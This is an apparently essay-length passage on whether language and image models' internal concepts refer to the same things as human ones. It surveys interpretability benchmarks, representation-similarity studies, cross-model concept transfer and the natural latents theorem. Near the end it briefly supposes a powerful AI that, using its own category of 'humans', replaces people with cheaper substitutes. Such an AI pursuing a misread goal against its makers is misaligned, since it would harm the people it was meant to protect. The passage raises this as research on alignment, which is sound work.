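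Chanin's audit of the standard autoencoder benchmarks gives another reason for caution. The automatic labelling test gave consistent scores when he ran it five times on one autoencoder, with a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of only 0.004. But nobody has shown that a high score means a feature has the content its label gives it. Chanin used artificial data with known features to check whether benchmarks reward autoencoders that recover the right features, but he couldn't check the labelling test this way because the artificial features didn't correspond to anything that words describe. Two other benchmarks failed more clearly, since at some settings their scores fell as the autoencoders received more training.

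### Changing one attribute at a time

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, added a test that can separate properties that usually occur together. They studied the image models CLIP and DINOv2, using photographs in which people had marked the attributes of birds or the objects in a scene. For each annotation, they found the feature, or group of up to three features, whose activity had the highest F1 score for matching it. They then subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder, because a larger set of features is more likely to contain a good match by chance.

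Next, they used an image generator to make pairs of pictures meant to differ in a single attribute. For example, it added spots to a bird's plain breast or removed an umbrella from a street. After checking the pairs, they kept 2,933 of birds and 2,534 of scenes. A feature that represents spotted breasts should become active when the spots appear, and one that represents umbrellas should become inactive when the umbrella disappears.

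Features that matched the annotations well did not always pass this test. With one common type of autoencoder, larger sets of features matched the bird annotations better, up to 2,048 features, but their scores on the edited pairs peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. Across autoencoders, the two scores rose together for birds. For scenes, they were unrelated when the researchers matched groups of features and negatively related when they matched single features. The four images that most strongly activated a feature matched to "sports ball" were all related to tennis, but one had no visible ball. The feature seems to have responded to tennis scenes, which usually contain a ball.

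Klotz and colleagues also checked features matched to attributes that the edit was not supposed to affect. These features changed in about 12% of cases for scenes and 21% for birds. The researchers consider these rates low, but one case in five is a lot for a test meant to isolate a single attribute. Some of the changes may come from faulty edits. When the researchers rechecked a sample of bird pairs that had passed an automatic filter, they rejected about 10%.

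The same method could help test whether a model's concept of fire refers to combustion or to the appearance of flames, but not with photographs alone. A photograph of burning logs would look the same as one of a perfect LED imitation, so no edit to the image could separate combustion from appearance. Text makes this easier, because researchers can add a sentence stating that the flames are LEDs.

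### Splitting and absorption

So far, the fire example has assumed that one feature corresponds to one concept. Klotz and colleagues describe two ways this can fail. In feature splitting, a single concept is spread over several features, so a model might have separate features for candles, house fires and forest fires. In feature absorption, a general feature stays inactive in some cases it should cover, and more specialised features are active instead. A "fire" feature might stay inactive for forest fires because a "wildfire" feature represents them. Anyone who assumed that the model's concept covers only the cases where the general feature is active would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't count forest fires as fires.

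Splitting appears to be common. Mueller and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy generally kept improving until it used about ten features, even for concepts as simple as tense. Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 features for each of 312 bird attributes, and half of the attributes used five or fewer. But a researcher who chooses the combination of features that best fits "fire" has used the human concept to decide which features belong together, so a good fit is weaker evidence that the model groups them the same way.

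The number of features also depends on the dictionary size the researcher chooses, and there is no agreed way to choose the right size. Williams and colleagues suggest that there may be no single correct way to divide a network into parts, just as biologists can study a body at the level of organs, cells or molecules. They would judge a division by how well it helps researchers explain, predict and change what the network does. If so, it may be better to study how the whole model treats smouldering peat than to look for the feature that is its concept of fire.

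### Yellow shovels

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, studied the whole set of features active for a word rather than single features. They measured the similarity of two words by the overlap between their sets, and compared the results with human judgements from classic psychology experiments. The sets recovered human categories such as birds no better than the model's original activity did. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but the correlation between the overlaps and such rankings was close to zero for most categories.

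The result about categories bears more directly on reference than the result about typicality. People who find penguins atypical still agree that they are birds, so typicality is part of how people think of birds and not part of what determines which animals the concept refers to.

Bolik and colleagues also tested what happens when a description becomes more specific. They built 200 sequences that began with a noun such as "shovel" and added up to five adjectives, one at a time. A yellow shovel is no less a shovel for being yellow, so the features that were active for "shovel" should stay active when "yellow" is added. They measured the share that did not:

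*R* = (features active for "shovel" but not for "yellow shovel") / (features active for "shovel")

If 50 features were active for "shovel" and 15 of them disappeared, *R* would be 0.3. To keep the comparison fair, the study used only the model's activity on the noun itself. It reports a substantial mismatch between people's judgments of how a concept changed and the changes in active features. The method does not inevitably cause the loss, because sufficiently large autoencoders mostly kept the original features in a simulation that combined known features. However, some autoencoders allow only a fixed number of active features, so they must drop old ones to make room for new ones.

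The model may still treat a yellow shovel as a shovel, because some of the lost features may have represented something about the text, such as a noun that comes straight after "a". So the finding makes it risky to infer what a concept applies to from a list of active features. If "fire" and "small fire" activate noticeably different sets of features, a researcher can't infer that the model applies different concepts to them.

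### Looking for counterexamples

People label features with concepts they already have. Suppose a feature responds to anything that makes people leave a building in a hurry, including fires, gas leaks and bomb threats. If the passages that activate it most strongly all happen to be about fires, a reader will label it "fire". The label is accurate for those passages, but the feature may follow a category that people have no word for. Automatic labelling has the same weakness, because the model that writes the labels learned its vocabulary from people.

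The best reply is to look for cases that the label gets wrong. In a behavioural test, the tester must suspect a particular proxy before she can design a minimal pair for it. With access to the model's internals, she can also start from the feature and search millions of passages for ones that activate it but don't fit the label, or that fit the label but don't activate it. In the invented example, she would learn more from the 30 passages that were not about fire than from the F1 score. If most of them were about gas leaks, she would have a new hypothesis to test. Each counterexample rules out some candidates, but others may still agree with the label in every passage she has searched.

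In the earlier example, the system's "fire" state stays inactive when a ranger reports hot ground and smoke, and the system sends no crew. A researcher could add the direction for that state and see whether the system now sends one. If it does, she has found the cause of the mistake without waiting for a real fire to expose it. But the state might refer to fire and wrongly miss smouldering peat, or it might refer to visible flames and be right every time. Her measurements fit both descriptions. To choose between them, she would need a theory of content and perhaps a record of what the system's training rewarded.

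## Does a similar arrangement of concepts mean that they refer to the same things?

A researcher who studies one feature at a time can always question whether it tracks fire or something that usually occurs with fire. She could instead look at how close the model's "fire" state is to its other states. It might be close to "smoke" and "ash", further from "lamp", and very far from "treaty". If human concepts are arranged in the same way, that might be evidence that the model's concept of fire refers to the same things as ours. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists go further and hold that such relations give a concept its meaning.

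### Meaning as a place among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend this view against Bender and Koller's octopus argument, which they think simply assumes that meaning depends on reference. They reply that "justice" has a meaning although nobody can point to it, and that people understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists. Their main example is the postage stamp. People can imagine stamps that are made of clear glass, larger than a house, or made by intelligent ants out of pheromones. These stamps have almost nothing physical in common, but they all have the same role, which is that people pay for them and attach them to letters to get the letters delivered.

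According to conceptual-role semantics, a concept's meaning consists in its relations to the thinker's other concepts. For example, the equation *F* = *ma* relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them, and people can use it without knowing much about what the three terms refer to. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role that matters for some concepts and not for others. They argue that a language model can learn many conceptual roles from text because those roles shaped what people wrote, just as someone could work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produces them. So investigators can find out what a model means only by examining how its internal states relate to each other, not by inspecting its training data.

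Piantadosi and Hill also argue that reference can't determine the concept of a stamp, because nobody has considered every possible stamp. Putnam would disagree, since he thought that "water" applied to H₂O long before anyone had considered H₂O. The two models trained on matching texts from before 1750 have exactly the same internal relations, so their "water" states have the same conceptual role. By the reasoning of Putnam's Twin Earth example, they still refer to different liquids. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this because they separate meaning from reference, but a fire service needs to know which things the system will treat as fires.

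Their one claim about reference is that someone who has the right relations between concepts can use those relations to determine what the concepts refer to. The computer scientist Anders Søgaard has defended a similar idea for language models. He thinks their vectors can have roughly the same structure as the things people write about. If that structure is rich enough, it may fit the world in only one way. Similarly, someone with a map that shows only unnamed dots and the distances between them could work out which towns the dots stand for, if no other towns are the same distances apart. Whether this works for concepts depends on how closely the arrangements match and whether anything else has the same arrangement.

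### Measuring the similarity of two arrangements

Researchers compare two models by giving both the same items and checking whether the items relate to each other in similar ways within each model. They can't compare the models' vectors entry by entry, because each model has its own coordinates and often a different number of them.

One common measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. It compares two tables, one for each model, that record how similar every item is to every other. If the rows of *X* and *Y* are the two models' vectors for the same items, with the average vector subtracted, then

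CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the tables are proportional, and it stays the same if someone rotates either space or enlarges it evenly. As a small invented example, suppose that each model gives a word only one number. The first puts "bonfire", "candle" and "iceberg" at 1, 0 and −1, and the second puts them at 1, 1 and −2. The formula then gives 3² / (2 × 6) = 0.75. Both models put the iceberg at the far end, but they disagree about how close the candle is to the bonfire.

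Another measure counts mutual nearest neighbours. For each item, the researchers list its *k* closest neighbours in each model, calculate what fraction of the *k* neighbours appear in both lists, and average this fraction over all items. If the models were unrelated, the expected score would be *k*/(*n* − 1) for *n* items, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

Researchers can also try to align the two spaces directly. They take pairs of vectors *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ that represent the same item in the two models, and find the rotation *R*, possibly combined with a reflection, that minimises the sum of ‖*Ra*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ‖². *R* can't stretch the first space. If the two arrangements have the same shape, *R* should also map items left out of the fitting close to their counterparts in the second space.

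All of these methods require someone to specify which item in one model corresponds to which item in the other. That is easy when two language models read the same words. To compare a language model with an image model, researchers usually rely on captioned photographs.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed that models converge on a shared representation of reality as they become larger and more capable, whatever kind of data they learn from. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. On this analogy, photographs and texts are different shadows of the same world. Landau and Keren distinguish a modest reading of the hypothesis, that models converge on the statistical structure behind their data, from a stronger one, that they are discovering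 the structure of reality itself.

The best-known evidence comes from Huh and colleagues, who compared language models with DINOv2, an image model trained only on pictures. Using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, they counted how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in a language model and in DINOv2. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with DINOv2.

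Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, suspected that 1,024 items were too few. An item's nearest neighbour in a small collection may not be very near, and two models may match the item to the same neighbour because the collection has nothing closer. For example, if the collection has only two cars, both models might match one with the other. In a larger collection, the image model might match a car with one photographed from the same angle, while the language model matches it with a caption about the same make of car, so the models would disagree even though both matches are reasonable.

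Koepke and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with much larger collections. The agreement between DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Agreement on the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The size of the collection can't fully explain the drop, because pairs of image models and pairs of language models kept much more of their agreement in the same collections.

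A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times what chance would produce with 15 million items. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail. When they compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of a fixed number of neighbours, agreement hardly changed as the collection grew. The original study compared ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so it had measured this coarser kind of agreement.

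Short captions might have limited the agreement, since they leave out much of what a picture shows. To test this, Koepke and colleagues used descriptions of up to 500 words for each image. Longer descriptions improved agreement, but the gains stopped between 100 and 250 words. The image and language models reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two image models on a measure that correlates all the pairwise similarities. They reached 83–92% on CKA, because CKA depends mostly on the few directions along which the items differ most.

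Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently, though some of their results fit this less well. Within single categories, agreement between image and language models was 77–85% of the level between two image models. Agreement on the average positions of whole categories was similar, with a score of 0.79, or about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of image models.

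If they are right about the details, a good overall score would be weak evidence of what a "fire" state refers to. Broad agreement means that campfires are near house fires and far from boats, which would be true whether the state refers to combustion or visible flames. The two possibilities differ for LED fireplaces, which appear to have flames but don't burn, and for smouldering peat, which burns without flames. An image model might well put an LED fireplace next to a real one, while a language model might put it among the electric heaters.

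Huh and colleagues also predicted that agreement would keep rising as language models improved. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including many newer ones. The trend partly continued when they ranked models by how well they predicted text or completed everyday descriptions, but agreement levelled off when they ranked them by scores on tests of reasoning and general knowledge.

### Scores that come from chance or architecture

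Even coarse agreement may be weaker than it looks. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger models can get higher similarity scores simply because they are larger. The CKA score of two unrelated models grows roughly in proportion to *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of entries in each vector and *n* is the number of items. Larger models usually have more entries per vector, so they look more alike. They also have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 32-layer models allow 1,024 comparisons and two 80-layer models allow 6,400, so the larger pair is more likely to get a high score by chance.

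Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the pairs, so that each item in one model is matched with a random item in the other. They do this many times, repeating the whole calculation for each shuffle, including the search for the best layers, and choose a threshold that few of the shuffled scores exceed. They count real scores below the threshold as zero and rescale the rest so that perfect agreement is still 1. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 would become 0.2.

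After this correction, the convergence that CKA and similar measures had shown largely disappeared. Image and language models still placed the same items near each other, but the distances did not match. Gröger and colleagues propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge only on shared neighbourhoods. Koepke and colleagues object that in a set of about a thousand items, these neighbourhoods again reflect only broad categories.

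Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, trace such disputes to researchers' different standards of agreement. They arrange these standards in a lattice, ordered by how much each one demands. The Platonic hypothesis is that agreement holds by the standard at the top, but overlap between neighbours is a standard near the bottom.

A more basic doubt about similarity scores is that they can be high even between untrained models. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 language models and to versions of them with random parameters. The untrained models had an average CKA similarity of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. Overlap between nearest neighbours was also higher for the untrained models, at 0.592 against 0.435. Usama and Chang attribute this to shared architecture, since networks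 of similar design can process a text in similar ways before training. If reference requires learning, the untrained models' states don't refer to anything, so a high similarity score can't be enough to establish shared reference.

The size of the difference is uncertain. Usama and Chang report scores of 0.83 to 0.90 for the trained models when they group the problems by difficulty, which is hard to reconcile with an overall score of 0.612. They also used the uncorrected version of CKA, with only 800 items and vectors of a thousand entries or more. Gröger and colleagues found that such conditions inflate scores, though it isn't obvious why the inflation would favour untrained models.

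They also found that pairs of trained models were slightly more alike on problems where the two models gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same answer (0.906). Two systems can therefore arrange a set of cases in much the same way and still lack a shared extension, because they disagree about the cases.

### Moving "elephant" from one model to another

The strongest evidence that arrangements match comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026). Murphy and Brostow moved vectors from one model to another and observed what the second model did. Their method relies on the Jacobian lens, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues had introduced earlier that year.

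The lens gives each word a vector based on how a model's activity affects its output. At the last step, a language model scores each word *t* by calculating *u*ₜ · *h*, where *h* is the activity in the final layer and *u*ₜ is a vector that belongs to the word. Suppose that researchers add a small vector *δ* to the activity at an earlier layer. The final activity then changes by about *Jδ*. Here *J* is the Jacobian, a table that records how much each entry of the final activity changes when each entry of the earlier activity does. Apart from a rescaling step, the word's score changes by about

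*u*ₜ · *Jδ* = (*J*ᵀ*u*ₜ) · *δ*

The vector *v*ₜ = *J*ᵀ*u*ₜ is the word's lens vector. Of all the vectors of a given length that the researchers could add, the one along *v*ₜ raises the word's score the most. The Jacobian varies with the text, so the researchers average it over many passages.

Murphy and Brostow first compared how 23 language models arrange their lens vectors for the same words, using a version of CKA that corrects for the number of items. In the later layers, models from different families had an average CKA of 0.78. When the researchers gave ten models random layers and kept only their trained word vectors, the score was 0.57. In this test, training the layers made the models more alike.

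They then tried to move concepts from Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained only on text, to Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. They calculated lens vectors in both models, using the point in Qwen where it has processed an image as a grid of patches but hasn't yet combined it with the text. They fitted a rotation from Llama's vectors to Qwen's on 1,446 words, which didn't include the names of the objects they planned to test. Then they subtracted Llama's vector for "dog" from its vector for "elephant", rotated the result, and added it to every patch of a photograph of a dog. When they asked Qwen what was in the picture, it output "elephant".

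They repeated this for 24 swaps among 12 kinds of object, with vectors from four language models. Qwen named the new object in 87% of tests, compared with 99% when they used Qwen's own vectors. In another test, the picture showed two photographs side by side, and the researchers changed only one half. Qwen reported the new object in that half alone 92% of the time. A rotation fitted on shuffled word pairs never had this effect.

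To check whether the vector merely made Qwen more likely to output the word "elephant", Murphy and Brostow asked ten questions that didn't name the object, such as whether it had legs or wheels. On questions where the right answer differed between the two objects, Qwen gave the answer for the new object 74% of the time, against 6% without the vector. Writing the new object's name in the prompt produced that answer only 17–21% of the time. So the vector affected how Qwen described the object as well as what it called it.

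Even so, the transfer doesn't require much knowledge of elephants. Murphy and Brostow also tried GloVe vectors, an older kind calculated from how often words occur together. When they rotated these into Qwen, it named the new object in 51% of tests. Simple word counts therefore capture a good part of the arrangement, although the language models' vectors worked considerably better.

Qwen had learned from both images and text, so the text might have given its visual states the same arrangement as a language model's. Murphy and Brostow therefore tested 19 image classifiers that had never received any text. Each classifier sorts photographs into 1,000 numbered classes and has an output vector for every class, so the lens works as it does for words. They fitted a rotation on nearly 600 class names and tested it on 120 others. On average, a vector transferred from a language model raised the odds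 of the intended class about twentyfold relative to the other classes. Vectors from the classifiers had a similar effect on the language models. The transfer worked in both directions for all 437 pairs of models.

These effects were only 20–23% as large as those of the receiving model's own vectors, measured by the change in log-odds. About two thirds of the increase also went to closely related classes. The intended class rose more than all its relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance. The vectors were therefore better at moving a classifier towards the right general category than at picking out the right class within it, much as Koepke and colleagues would expect.

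The classifiers had learned without text, but people had decided which photographs belonged in the same class, and that seems to matter. Murphy and Brostow added a simple classifier to image models that had learned without any human categories. The ordinary activity of those models still resembled that of language models, but their lens vectors matched less well than those of the same models with random layers.

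People also supplied the pairs for the fitting. Murphy and Brostow matched "candle" in one model with "candle" in the other, and they attached the names to the classifiers' numbered classes. The transfer disappeared when they shuffled these pairs. Their experiment is good evidence that once people have matched several hundred concepts, the arrangement helps to predict where others belong. It doesn't show that anyone could have found the first matches from the arrangement alone, and it can't guarantee that the predictions would be right for words they didn't test.

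### Structures that fit more than one set of objects

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general problem in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell's claim that we learn only the structure of the physical world from science. Newman argued that, if so, we learn little more than how many things there are. For example, given any pattern of relations among four objects, we can pair each object with one of any four coins and call two coins "related" whenever their partners are related. The coins then have the same structure as the objects.

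Putnam later made a similar argument about words. Suppose we pair every fire in the world with a lake. We then reinterpret the language so that "fire" refers to those lakes and "hot" applies to whatever is paired with something hot. "Fires are hot" is still true, because each of those lakes is paired with a hot thing. We can do the same for every other word, and every true sentence will stay true. Putnam concluded that even a complete list of true sentences would not determine what the words refer to.

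The usual reply is that "has swapped places with something hot" isn't a genuine way for things to resemble or affect each other. If a match between concepts and objects has to preserve real relations, such as similarity in colour or cause and effect, most of these strange interpretations disappear. But then structure alone doesn't determine what the concepts refer to, because something else must make distance in a model's space stand for similarity in colour rather than some other relation. More than one match between concepts and objects can also preserve the same relations.

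Suppose, for example, that red, yellow, green and blue lie in that order around a circle, with a distance of 1 between neighbours and 2 between opposites. A model has four unlabelled states with the same distances between them. There are 24 ways to match the states with the colours, and eight of them preserve every distance, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn or a reflection. Based on the distances alone, each state could therefore stand for any of the four colours.

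The wheel becomes easier to match if it is irregular:

| Red–yellow | Yellow–green | Green–blue | Blue–red | Matchings that preserve every distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If only one side is short, the two closest states must be red and yellow, but we can't tell which is which. Making the yellow–green side longer lets us tell them apart. But this depends on differences of only 0.2, so errors of that size in the model's distances could make a wrong matching look best.

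Even if the states match the colours in only one way, they could also match other sets of objects with the same distances between them, such as four villages. As a network of concepts grows, unrelated things become less likely to share its structure by accident. But the most serious alternative referents for a "fire" state are closely related to fire. What people write about fire reproduces much of how fires relate to smoke, heat and damage. A structure might be rich enough to show that the state doesn't refer to lakes, and still fit both fires and reports of fires.

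### Matching 93 colours without labels

Real colours are irregular enough for researchers to try such a matching. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, used ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision, who had scored pairs drawn from 93 colours from 0 to 7 for how similar they looked. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs from the codes web designers use to specify colours.

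The researchers then looked for the best matching between the people's colours and a model's colours without using their names. If *D*ᵢⱼ is the distance between colours *i* and *j* for people, *D*′ₖₗ is the distance between colours *k* and *l* for the model, and *Γ*ᵢₖ is the weight on matching *i* with *k*, the method tries to minimise

Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² *Γ*ᵢₖ *Γ*ⱼₗ

The sum is small when pairs that are close for people are matched with pairs that are close for the model. There are about 10¹⁴⁴ ways to match 93 colours one to one, so the computer can't try them all. The researchers ran the search 500 times from different starting points, kept the result with the best fit, and only then used the names to check it. They also compared people's ratings with two standard formulas for the distance between colours, RGB and LAB.

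| Compared with people who have typical colour vision | Correlation of the ratings or distances | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |

Random matching would get about 1% of the colours right. The LAB formula correlated with people's ratings nearly as well as GPT-4 did but matched only four of the 93 colours, so two sets of ratings can correlate highly and still differ greatly in the details. GPT-4's ratings contained enough of the irregularities in human colour similarity to identify 85 colours from the pattern alone. That result supports the structural view much better than a high correlation would.

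The result from Kawakita and colleagues falls short of showing that GPT-4's internal states refer to colours. They compared ratings, not internal states, and told the models which relation to rate. GPT-4 may also have learned from images, so the result isn't a clean test of what a model can learn from text alone.

The study also included 257 people with red–green colour blindness. When the researchers matched this group's similarity ratings with those of people who have typical vision, only 7.5% of the colours matched correctly. Yet a colour-blind customer who asks for red paint is asking for the same paint as anyone else, and will accept correction if he picks up the green. He still uses the word "red" to refer to red, even though his conception of it is unusual. Two people can therefore refer to the same colours even if their similarity judgements can't be matched, and the same might be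 true of a person and a model.

Other researchers have tried to match image and language models without any paired examples. Koepke and colleagues point out that one such study used sets of only 100 categories, and argue that such results don't extend to large, realistic collections. A set of 100 broad categories is also unlikely to distinguish a log fire from an LED imitation.

Even a perfect match between two models' concepts would not settle what those concepts refer to. Suppose that two models both group LED fireplaces with campfires and leave out smouldering peat. Their "fire" states would match exactly. Landau and Keren argue that comparing structure can't show whether both models are representing fire and making the same mistakes, or both are correctly representing things that look like flames. They suggest that researchers ask what the shared states enable each model to do.

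## When can one system's concepts be translated into another's?

A researcher who tries to match a model's "fire" state with the human concept assumes that the model has such a state. But two systems can make the same predictions with different internal variables, so a model might predict where smoke will appear without having anything that corresponds to fire. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that a counterpart must exist under certain conditions. The theorem concerns latent variables, which a system doesn't observe directly but infers to explain what it does observe. For example, someone who smells smoke and feels heat may infer that there is a fire.

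### The conditions for a guarantee

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each build a probabilistic model of the same observations. They agree on how to divide the observations into two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and they give every combination of values the same probability. But they may explain the observations with different latent variables, *A* for Alice and *B* for Bob.

The condition called mediation applies to both variables. It requires that once we know the latent variable's value, *X*₁ tells us nothing more about *X*₂:

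*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *A*) = *P*(*X*₁ | *A*) · *P*(*X*₂ | *A*)

The redundancy condition requires that either part of the observations alone is enough to work out the latent variable, so that *A* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂). The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is redundant in this sense if any small patch of the bicycle reveals it. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

The theorem is that if Alice's variable *A* is a natural latent, it is a function of any variable *B* of Bob's that satisfies mediation. Anyone who knew the value of *B* could work out the value of *A*. To see why, suppose that *B* has a particular value. By mediation, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are then independent, and so are *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂). But these two quantities are always equal, in Bob's model as well as Alice's, because the models agree about the observations. Independent quantities that are always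 equal cannot vary, so each value of *B* fixes a single value of *A*.

No weaker condition on Alice's variable would give her this guarantee. Bob could use *X*₁ as his latent variable, since someone who already knows *X*₁ learns nothing more about *X*₂ by looking at *X*₁ again. Alice's variable would then be a function of his only if she could work it out from *X*₁ alone. Bob could also use *X*₂, so she must be able to work out her variable from *X*₂ alone as well. If both agents use natural latents, each variable determines the other.

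### A thousand coin flips

Suppose Alice and Bob watch 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and treat the first 500 and the last 500 as the two parts. Alice's latent variable is the coin's bias. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation. Each half gives an estimate of the bias with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 0.022, so the estimate from either half will usually fall between 0.56 and 0.64. Neither half is enough to determine the exact bias, but a rounded value comes close to satisfying redundancy. If Alice had treated single flips as the parts, redundancy would have failed badly, because one flip gives very little information about the bias.

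Bob might describe the coin's shape, its weight distribution and the way the thrower flips it. His model may contain no variable for bias, but if it predicts the flips as well as Alice's does, she can calculate the bias from his variables, at least approximately.

The guarantee would not cover every variable in Bob's model. Suppose he also represents which mint made the coin, and two mints make coins with the same bias. He could not learn from any number of flips which of the two made this coin, so the mint is not redundant. Alice can leave mints out of her model and predict the flips just as well, and then nothing in her model corresponds to Bob's variable.

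Real variables rarely meet either condition exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version, with errors measured in bits. If one variable misses redundancy by at most *ε*ᵣ and another misses mediation by at most *ε*ₘ, then knowing the second leaves at most *ε*ₘ + 2*ε*ᵣ bits of uncertainty about the first. In their example, someone flips a coin in two batches of 1,000, and every bias is equally likely beforehand. Whether heads outnumbered tails in the first batch is about one bit of information. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, mainly because of coins that are nearly fair. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, so knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

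### Applying the theorem to fire

Temperature is one of the best candidates for a natural latent among human concepts. In a gas at equilibrium, any sizeable region gives nearly the same temperature reading. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about the arrangement of molecules in one region from the arrangement in a distant one. Kinds of animal may also qualify, since we can identify a penguin from either its head or its feet.

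Whether fire qualifies as a natural latent depends on the observations. The heat of the ground and the gases in the smoke can each reveal combustion, even when peat smoulders without flames. Two photographs from different angles can each show what look like flames, whether they come from a fire or an LED fireplace. Combustion could therefore be part of a natural latent for the first pair of observations, and the appearance of flames could be part of one for the second. Two agents who attend to different observations may end up with different concepts, and the theorem doesn't determine which of them has the concept of fire.

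People and a text-trained model share only the text. Suppose *X*₁ and *X*₂ are two newspaper reports of a fire. If the reporters saw the fire independently, the fire may explain what their reports have in common. If both newspapers copied a news agency, the agency's story explains it, and would do so even if there had been no fire. So even a perfect predictor of text could satisfy the theorem with a variable for what people wrote.

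The agents must also make the same predictions, at least about the observations in question, but a person and a language model would give different probabilities to the next sentence of a report. The theorem allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but it requires the predictions to match exactly. In an earlier post, *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth and Lorell said they did not know how to handle approximate agreement.

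In the post's small test of what happens when predictions differ, the same clustering program ran twice, from different starting points, on four measurements from each of about 150 iris flowers. Each run's labels carried about 1.57 bits of information, and knowing a flower's label in one run left only 0.22 bits of uncertainty about its label in the other. This is encouraging, but the two runs used the same program and measurements, so they had much more in common than a person and a language model do.

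Even a guaranteed translation may have little practical use. Because *X*₁ counts as a latent variable in the theorem, a recording of 500 flips determines the coin's approximate bias, though nobody would say that the recording has a concept of bias. A model that tracked every molecule on a moor would contain the information that the peat was burning, but extracting it might take an enormous calculation. The theorem puts no limit on how complicated the translation is. It also does not show that the system uses the translated variable when it decides whether to send a fire crew.

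### Yudkowsky's expectation of alien concepts

Wentworth thinks many kinds of mind would learn mostly the same concepts from the same world, a view called the natural abstraction hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, takes the opposing view, writing that an AI's thoughts are not built from human concepts and are "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth gave Yudkowsky's view a 10–20% chance of being basically correct.

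If an AI system's concepts are very hard or impossible to translate into human ones, Wentworth expects most plans for making powerful AI safe to fail. A system with the goal of keeping humans around would apply its own category of "humans", and might replace us with something that fits the category and uses fewer resources. In the extreme version of this argument, no faithful translation of human concepts exists. In the more realistic version, a translation exists but is very long in the system's internal terms, so its builders would have to specify it with great precision. The natural latents theorem doesn't rule out this second version, because it doesn't limit how long a translation can be.

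Yudkowsky's reply to the post was more qualified than the sentence Wentworth had quoted. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected larger differences in concepts related to what the system can do, and the largest in "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. For example, people call something easy to understand when it takes little mental effort. A system with nothing corresponding to effort might lack this concept, or might sort problems by which of its methods could solve them. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective. He also guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether training can reliably aim a system at an intended goal, even when the system has the right concept. Wentworth doubted this guess, because he doesn't expect training to do so either.

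Some commenters thought that a system that predicts people well must represent what they value. This is reasonable to expect of language models, because what people find easy or valuable affects what they write. Another commenter pointed out that a system whose concepts were completely untranslatable could not learn from human science books and would have to rediscover physics by experiment. These are good arguments against a complete failure of translation, but weaker ones against a partial failure. A model could predict what people call "easy" and still use a different category when it plans its own actions.

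### Concepts that people lack

Translation could also fail because a system has concepts that people don't. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), Cappelen and Dever imagine a community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches hospital records, weather data, court rulings and traffic logs, and finds a factor that predicts the deaths. It classifies some of the hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system as instances of it. The factor might be an unknown disease, which people could name, or a category that cuts across every distinction people make, which no description in our language would match.

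The theorem would not guarantee the community counterparts to the system's concepts, because it applies only when both make the same predictions, and the system predicts deaths that people can't. Concepts without human counterparts are therefore most likely where machines predict better than people do.

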